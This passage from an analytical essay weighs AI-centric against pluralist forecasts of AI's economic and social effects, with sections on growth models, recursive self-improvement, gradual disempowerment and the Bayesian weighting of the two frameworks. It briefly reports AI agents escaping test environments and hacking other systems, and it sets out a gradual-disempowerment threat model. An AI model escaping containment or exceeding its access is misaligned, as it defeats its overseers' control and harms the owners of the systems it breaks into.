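The AI Futures Project also disputes that safety explains why self-driving cars took two decades. Teenagers learn to drive in months, so the team thinks AI was slow because it learned inefficiently from data, which could change. But once a car can drive well, its developers still have to show that it is safe. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Even a perfect self-driving car would have to cover about 250 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that it beat that rate. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving 100 miles a day could do this in about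 eight months, which is far less than two decades, but a smarter driver would not shorten the test.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, extends the objection to jobs. The argument assumes that AI can do everything better than a human, and that AI ends up doing any job it does better. It would then also do any new jobs it creates. theahura thinks critics can dispute only the first assumption, which would make the debate entirely about capability. The second is just as doubtful, because it takes adoption for granted. Voters may insist on human judges, and if computing power is scarce, companies will use it where it earns most and keep hiring people for the rest.

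### The slowest necessary step

In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of those eleven months, so an AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only days. Eleven months was still far quicker than usual, because governments paid for production before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another. People can therefore shorten delays that come from outside the technology, but they have to decide to do so.

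*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) builds on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If 90% of a ten-year process becomes instant, the other 10% still takes a year, so the whole process is only ten times faster. If 99% becomes instant, it is a hundred times faster. Automating the next 9% therefore brings another tenfold gain. A forecaster who expects AI to do "almost everything" needs to say whether that means 90% or 99%.

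A related rule, Gustafson's law, is more encouraging. People with faster machines often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI helped companies pick candidates well enough that half succeeded, each trial would still take years, but the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build the idea of a slowest step into a model of the whole economy. Total output *Y* depends on the output *Yᵢ* of every task:

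*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, however abundant the others become. At σ = 0.5, ten tasks that each produce 10 units give a total of 1. If nine of them become unlimited, the total rises to 10, the same tenfold limit as before.

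The predicted GDP gain depends heavily on σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a calculation by Charles Jones, one of the model's two designers, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That result corresponds to a σ of about 0.2 in the formula above, whereas with a σ of 0.5, GDP would double.

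Jones and Tonetti find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once the last tasks limiting output have been automated. Their model allows for the explosion that many AI-centric forecasters expect, but decades later than they expect it.

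In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model spreads innovation across all tasks, although the profit from fixing a bottleneck should draw innovation towards it. He would also add digital workers to the model, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

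Coey is right about the incentive, but an incentive doesn't guarantee success. American builders have had good reasons to become more productive for half a century, yet construction productivity is lower than it was in 1970. At the other extreme, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human work would persist even with unlimited computing power if an essential physical task were impossible to automate at any price, but it is hard to name such a task. Pluralists have a stronger case when they argue that automating physical work will be slow and expensive.

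### Bottlenecks in AI research

The objection should be strongest for AI research, because a company mostly needs nobody's permission to run experiments on its own computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. Their condition depends on three percentages:

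- *a* is how much faster new improvements arrive when algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI.
- *b* is how much faster they arrive when AI becomes 1% more capable.
- *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

Progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so the growth rate falls over time. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *b* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up.

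Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research 15% more productive. The actual gain since the launch of coding agents had been about 9%, though it was rising. They published this in September 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, so the gap may have narrowed.

A shortage of good human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could hold *b* down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI must come to need less computing power to run, because otherwise a company with a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of automated researchers, however clever they are. As AI speeds up the tasks it can do, the tasks that only humans can do make up more of the cost of research and eventually determine its pace.

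Electrification is a poor guide to how fast AI companies will use AI, or how fast AI will spread in office work that people can hand over to it and check, but a better guide for work that requires new buildings, tests on people or changes in the law. AI companies could progress very rapidly while hospitals and building sites change slowly.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

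1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people can vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, and those that refuse lose out.
3. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like one that lives on oil revenue.
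4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. Companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying, and citizens who live on state payments have less leverage over the state.
5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The second step is close to Dafoe's argument about competition, which they cite. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenario is still technologically determinist, even though it is gradual and covers politics and culture. He complains that all its feedback loops make matters worse and that people in it lose their jobs and power with little organised resistance. He expects some groups to defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it and others to fight it, with results that vary with each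 country's institutions.

His criticism is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They think AI could help a state predict and shut down unrest, and that automating the police and army would replace people who might refuse orders. They also propose limits on AI and taxes on its revenue, but expect these to be stopgaps, since countries that restrict AI could fall behind those that don't.

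Their answer on protest has a timing problem, however. A state must build an automated army before it can use it against a revolt. People would probably start losing jobs well before that, while the police were still human and elections still mattered.

Jedlička points to English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, but their success varied. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in 1811–12, but the government sent thousands of troops against them and the industry went on mechanising. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 had more success, as farmers in many districts were slow to bring the machines back.

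### Can expecting AI disrupt society?

Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of advanced AI, possibly before anyone builds it. By his definition, the response has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest alone is not enough. If enough people believe that superintelligence is near, they may redirect or stop its development, so the forecast can be self-defeating. Critics of forecasts about a race with China have the opposite worry, that those forecasts could be self-fulfilling.

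American opinion in 2026 is unfriendly enough to AI to make this plausible. AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Governments have also begun to act. Since August the European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose AI models' access to the market and fine their providers. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In mid-2026 an American government order led Anthropic to switch off two models, which showed that a government could interrupt the use of AI within hours.

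None of this has visibly slowed AI's development, and Jedlička says that protests are too small to stop its spread. The largest response to the expectation of advanced AI so far has been investment, which could help the forecast come true. Jedlička allows for expectations that speed AI up, so the investment boom may fit his definition better than the protests do. His theory is hard to test because a boom, a ban and a revolt could all count in its favour, and he gives no dates or probabilities.

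His argument weakens frameworks that derive politics from AI capability. If two countries with the same AI can have different political outcomes because one has stronger unions or more worried voters, a forecaster can't predict either outcome from capability alone. But the investment, laws and protests are all responses to AI, so someone who accepted his argument could still make AI the main subject of their work, though they would spend less time on test scores and more on elections and social movements.

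### Turning a record into a weight

A forecaster who finds both frameworks partly convincing can use the record of past technologies as a starting point for deciding how much to trust each. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that reasoning from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than past ones. But the record can justify giving such a change a low starting probability without setting it at zero.

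In the article that Conversable Economist discusses, Jones names nine inventions, from electric lighting to the internet, and observes that none of them changed the long-run growth rate of the American economy. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to such a record. It gives the next invention a chance of

(0 + 1) / (9 + 2) ≈ 9%.

The steam engine helped start modern economic growth, and counting it as a success raises the success rate to 2/12, or about 17%. The rate nearly doubles depending on the reference class, and neither list includes a technology that could do research by itself.

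Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change the starting point. For two frameworks, it is

new odds = old odds × (probability the first gave to what happened ÷ probability the second gave to it).

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds, and the two frameworks had given these imaginary probabilities to four results.

| Result | AI-centric | Pluralist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passed a named coding test | 80% | 40% | 2 |
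| AI proved a listed open theorem | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Unemployment stayed at or below 8% | 60% | 90% | 2/3 |
| Economic growth stayed at or below 5% | 45% | 90% | 1/2 |

If the results are independent, their ratios can be multiplied. The two capability results favour the AI-centric framework by 6 to 1, which gives it a weight of 6/7, or 86%, on capability questions. The two effect results favour the pluralist framework by 3 to 1, which gives the AI-centric framework a weight of 25% on effect questions. Pooling all four results gives the AI-centric framework a weight of 67% on both kinds of question.

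The difference matters for the next forecast. If the AI-centric framework gives mass unemployment a 40% chance and the pluralist one gives it 10%, the effect weights produce

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%,

while the pooled weight produces 30%.

Correlated results should count for less than independent ones. Suppose any AI able to prove the theorem would also pass the coding test. Once the theorem is proved, the test result adds no further evidence, so the two results together favour the AI-centric framework by only 3 to 1, and the framework's weight on capability falls from 86% to 75%. Low unemployment and modest growth may also share a cause, such as companies adopting AI slowly.

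Establishing what a framework implied is often harder than calculating how strongly the evidence supports it. Many AI-centric forecasters expect unemployment to stay low until AI can do nearly every job. They might have given low unemployment in 2026 a 90% chance, as pluralists did, in which case the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the outcome would favor neither view. Normal economic statistics today are therefore weak evidence about what would happen after full automation. Forecasters need to write down their probabilities beforehand, because afterwards it is easy to claim that a framework implied whatever happened.

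### When a small probability should guide a decision

A planner can doubt a forecast and still prepare for it. Jones expects bottlenecks to slow AI's economic benefits, but he supports heavy spending on AI safety. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he adds that weak links may slow the benefits while speeding up the risks, because breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. For example, an attacker could use AI to hack the financial system without first automating the economy.

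Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, based on a value of $10 million per life. This is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works.

Even if the spending cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, it would be worth $10,000 a person, or about $170 billion a year for the United States over twenty years. Jones thinks it is easy to justify $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP.

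Irreversible harm deserves particular attention. A government that delays a safe technology for a year loses a year of benefits and can then go ahead, while one that rushes a fatal technology can't correct its mistake. But delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before a cure arrives.

Calculations of this kind can support opposite policies. In one by Jones (2025), a society should accept a 33% chance that AI kills everyone in return for much faster growth if the benefit of extra income declines fairly slowly as people get richer. If the benefit declines faster, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, but even then a society might accept 25% if AI would also halve death rates.

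Very large stakes make the problem worse. A project with one chance in a billion of saving 10¹⁶ future lives has an expected value of ten million lives, which would outrank almost anything else a government does. People with opposite plans can use the same number, since those who want to race China to superintelligence and those who want a treaty to ban it can both say they are preventing a permanent catastrophe.

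Planners can limit this by asking for evidence of how likely the outcome is, independent of how much is at stake. They also need to estimate how much an action would reduce the risk and how it might increase it. Cheap, reversible measures need less evidence than expensive or permanent ones. In the 1930s, for example, the fear of bombing gave Britain a better reason to buy stretchers than to make concessions to Hitler.
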